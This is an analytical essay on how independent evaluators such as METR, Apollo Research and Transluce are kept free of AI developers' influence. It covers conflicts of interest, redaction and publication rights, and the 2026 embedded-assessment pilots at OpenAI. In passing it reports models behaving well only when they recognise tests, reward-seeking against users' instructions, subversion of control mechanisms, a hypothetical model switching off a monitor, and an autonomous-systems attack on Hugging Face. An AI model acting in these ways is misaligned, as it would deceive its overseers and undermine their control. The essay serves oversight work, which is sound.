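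Friendships are harder to regulate. Under METR's conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down a potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This test can catch ties that a checklist would miss, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if held to the standard for financial auditors, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. This is a good argument for keeping particular people off particular projects, but a weaker one for excluding the whole organisation, since it could assign other staff.

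### Publication rights and disclosure

A veto is much worse for readers than redaction, the removal of confidential material at the developer's request, because readers may never learn that a vetoed report existed. When a report is redacted, the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing, if the contract allows it.

In its letter, the Forum asks that the evaluator have full editorial control. It would allow redaction only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are fairly broad, and Anthropic's stated reason for cutting METR's evidence, that it could speed up competitors, would probably count as protecting intellectual property. The Forum's terms would make it hard to suppress an awkward conclusion, but they might not have given readers much more of the evidence for METR's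 conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The company can correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The public may get a redacted report while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one, so that at least some people with power over the company can check the reasoning.

Good publication terms are of little use to an evaluator that fears losing future access, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address that fear. The Forum partly addresses it in its letter, which asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings and calls for funding that would continue after such findings. The letter specifically mentions retaliatory lawsuits, but a company can also retaliate by declining to renew access. For a joint study, a more practical protection would be to agree at the start that the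 evaluator keeps enough access to repeat its main tests after publication. Apollo did not have that in 2025, at least for the models' hidden reasoning.

Disclosure covers what the evaluator may say about all these terms. Apollo uses "meta-transparency" to mean the evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits under which it worked. METR had such a right in November and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could at least see where its argument relied on undisclosed evidence. METR (2026) had also followed good practice earlier in the year when it updated a review of an Anthropic risk report. It published both versions and recommended the original, which addressed the report as METR had first received it.

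### The 2025 study, term by term

Apollo's norms don't show whether OpenAI paid Apollo for the joint study, because Apollo published them ten weeks later and they describe only what it generally asks for. AEF-1 came out even later, so Apollo and OpenAI could not have broken it. Both documents are useful for deciding what to ask for in the next study.

| Term | Disclosed in September 2025 | Left unsaid | What to agree next time |
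|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nothing | Whether OpenAI paid Apollo, in money or in free use of models | Publish who pays and anything else of value that changes hands; no pay that depends on results |
| Other business | OpenAI had renewed its partnership with Apollo | What the renewal covered, and whether it came before or after the results | List all current and expected contracts, including product sales |
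| Staff interests | Roles by organisation | Who did which task, and whether any of them had shares in OpenAI, a recent job there or an offer of one | Name people by task; keep anyone with shares or a pending offer off the evaluation |
| Publication rights | Each side issued its own announcement | Whether either could edit, delay or block the paper or the other's announcement | No veto over the evaluator's own account; redaction on listed grounds and within a time limit |
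| Disclosure | The division of work; rate-limited access to hidden reasoning until the project ended | How tight the limits were, and what Apollo could say about them | The evaluator may describe its access, any refusals and any redactions |

The most serious gap is the missing information about publication rights, because readers can't judge how much weight to give the criticism in Apollo's announcement without knowing whether OpenAI could block the announcement. The missing information about payment would be the easiest to supply. It would be normal for an evaluator to charge a fee or for researchers to collaborate unpaid, so either organisation could say in a sentence which arrangement applied without revealing a trade secret.

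## When the former co-author returns as an assessor

On 16 November 2026, fourteen months after their joint study, Apollo and OpenAI announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing the company's models and publishing their own reports. Apollo would no longer need OpenAI's agreement on every sentence, but it would still depend on OpenAI for access to everything it examined. Within three weeks, the two were arguing in public about how much access Apollo would have.

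### From joint papers to the pilot

Apollo Research lists assessments of six OpenAI models between November 2025 and July 2026, all for system cards. The two organisations also wrote more papers together. One showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Another, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), found that production reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards, even when this goes against users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

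Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to keep building frontier models safely. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI asked Apollo to check the same four claims, with some changes to the wording.

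| Subject | Apollo's version, October 2026 | OpenAI's version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training did not incentivise subversion | The same |
| Tests | Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | Models never attempted subversion | The same |
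| Monitoring | The developer would detect subversive reasoning | Such reasoning would be detectable |

Two of the changes make the claims easier to satisfy. If a model behaves well in every test because it recognises the tests, OpenAI's second claim is true but Apollo's may be false. The 2025 study gave good reason to take that possibility seriously. A model's reasoning can also be detectable in principle even if nobody is monitoring the session. Apollo evidently accepted the softer wording, since it used much the same phrases when it announced the pilot. Readers of the eventual reports should still notice which version Apollo has confirmed.

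Apollo's history with OpenAI could bias its judgment in either direction. If OpenAI trained any of the models under assessment with a method derived from the 2025 one, Apollo would partly be reviewing its own work. But Apollo has also co-published evidence that production training encourages models to seek reward. Reward-seeking isn't subversion, but that finding would make it awkward for Apollo to endorse the training without qualification. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The most useful disclosure would be whether the models had received any anti-scheming training that Apollo helped to design.

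### What Apollo can publish

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the publication terms, under which Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Listing those questions is valuable because it stops readers from taking an omission as approval. Apollo has also shown that it is willing to withhold a verdict. In February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

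OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Suppose Apollo found that some of OpenAI's coding exercises gave full marks to models that had switched off a monitor. Its draft might include the scoring code and the number of affected exercises, and OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove both as trade secrets. The public report could still conclude that training had rewarded subversion and say that the supporting evidence was confidential. But readers couldn't tell whether the flaw affected ten exercises or ten thousand, or whether Apollo had understood the code correctly. METR's November assessment of Anthropic ended up in roughly this position.

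The stated terms therefore do not allow OpenAI to withhold findings merely because they are unfavourable. EconoTimes writes that OpenAI may remove confidential information, which is closer to the terms, although Apollo mentions only requests in its summary. The protection is limited, because evidence of a fault in training will often be confidential as well as embarrassing, and OpenAI can then object on grounds of confidentiality.

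A stricter rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's staff. If an employee told Apollo that a team had ignored warnings from a monitor, Apollo could not publish this on the employee's word. It would have to verify the claim independently, for instance from monitoring records, or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

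A reasonable case for this rule is that employees can be mistaken or out of date, and an unchecked remark is poor evidence for a public report. But employees also know things that nobody wrote down, and Apollo may have no way to publish those without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI also has some control over which conversations take place. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps when the assessors know whom they want, but it doesn't help much with an employee who would rather not raise a serious worry in front of the company.

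OpenAI has also agreed to meta-transparency, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot and which partly makes up for these limits. OpenAI can keep a piece of evidence private, but Apollo may report the refusal. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined an attestation about monitoring, readers would know to be careful about claims on that topic, though they wouldn't know what the employee had said.

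### Transluce's shorter pilot

Transluce, a non-profit research lab and another of the four organisations OpenAI chose, has a narrower task. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

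Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace. The 2025 announcements included no such statement. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts is sensible, but a developer could also use this power to keep out a critic, so the number of people rejected would be worth publishing.

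Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions, as it can with Apollo, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo Research has pointed out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before a release. A similar ban would remove most of Apollo's second report, which is supposed to cover internal deployment.

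Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI. Disagreements over access or redaction also go to this committee as the last step. This arrangement is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommended. The committee can then act on the findings, but the public has to trust it to do so.

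OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's access requests, but Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This may be the best of Transluce's terms, and a similar record would have been useful in Apollo's case.

### The pledge of 12 September

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, which is more than either pilot provides. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and details had emerged of an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argued later that month that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)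 warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access, resources and influence on decisions.

The November terms fell well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to speak to employees. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. According to EconoTimes, even Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, which may be why it called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

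OpenAI responded to the criticism by telling NPR that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It was right that no standards had been agreed, although the AI Evaluator Forum had already proposed some. But critics were mostly holding OpenAI to Altman's own phrase, and employees don't normally need approval to discuss their work with a colleague. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge.

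Mowshowitz was also glad that the pilots were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised:

- selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints (saved versions) from their training;
- relevant training data and test results, and records of interventions in training;
- monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged;
- researchers who could provide context, and the tools and computing power for independent tests.

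This is much more than an evaluator gets when testing a nearly finished model for a system card. The words "selected" and "relevant" also left plenty of room for disagreement.

### The December dispute

The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed at what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. The talks were continuing as of 5 December.

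Meinke and Chen may disagree less than it seems. Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, and OpenAI had said from the start that Apollo would work in two stages. A narrow first stage would also resemble METR's pilot, which OpenAI openly limited at first to its largest reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI's list for Apollo's first stage referred to models in the plural and included monitoring systems. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced. In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen didn't say what access OpenAI had intended to give.

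Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo. It wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced, that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's pledge, and that Apollo could not assess its four claims with that access. That seems right based on Meinke's description. Apollo could learn something about the first claim from one part of one model's training, but little about how models behaved in internal use or whether OpenAI's monitors would have detected that behavior.

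Apollo couldn't fully test even the first claim. Finding a reward for subversion in the part it examined would disprove the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because the reward might be in another part. Narrow access could therefore lead to bad news for OpenAI but not to the reassurance that the pilot was meant to offer. This gives OpenAI its own reason to widen the scope, particularly as it has argued that outside assessors such as Apollo make government-led oversight less necessary.

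### Two readings of the criticism

One reading of the dispute, which explains Meinke's actions fairly well, is that a former co-author can still speak against its partner. Apollo had written several papers with OpenAI, had six people's work there at stake, and was negotiating access. An evaluator too afraid of OpenAI to criticise it would have waited or complained privately. Chen's suggestion that Meinke wanted to influence the outcome doesn't count against this reading, because an assessor ought to press for the access it needs.

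But the criticism was fairly safe, because OpenAI had permitted it in advance. Apollo also had its own reasons to complain, since a thin assessment would damage its reputation. It is also easier to say that a company has shown you too little than to say that its models are dangerous. Apollo hasn't yet published a finding from the pilot, so nobody knows how it will treat evidence that reflects badly on OpenAI or on methods the two developed together.

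The other reading is that the developer still decides what outsiders can examine. This explains most of the terms, since OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and rules on its requests, keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to, and evidently was the first to interpret Apollo's scope. This reading explains meta-transparency less well, because OpenAI didn't have to grant it and it made the complaint possible. OpenAI's control also may not be final. If it widens Apollo's access after the criticism, publicity will have given Apollo some influence over the scope.

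Both readings are probably true. Apollo could say publicly that its access was too narrow, but saying so didn't give it the missing records. This is a good reason for someone negotiating an assessment to write the models, records and dates into the agreement before announcing it, rather than rely on a right to complain afterwards.

Neither reading settles much about the 2025 study. Apollo's willingness to criticise OpenAI in December 2026 doesn't show that it felt equally free in September 2025, when it had to agree a joint paper with OpenAI. Between those dates, Apollo also changed from a non-profit project into a company with investors and a product to sell. OpenAI's control over the pilot doesn't show that it steered the earlier research, in which it let Apollo read o3's hidden reasoning and publish an awkward result about an internal training run. Perhaps a developer is more generous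 with a co-author who is helping to solve a problem than with an assessor who may report one. Outsiders can argue about whether OpenAI kept to the terms of the pilot because enough of them are public, but Apollo and OpenAI disclosed too little about the terms of the joint study for anyone to do the same.
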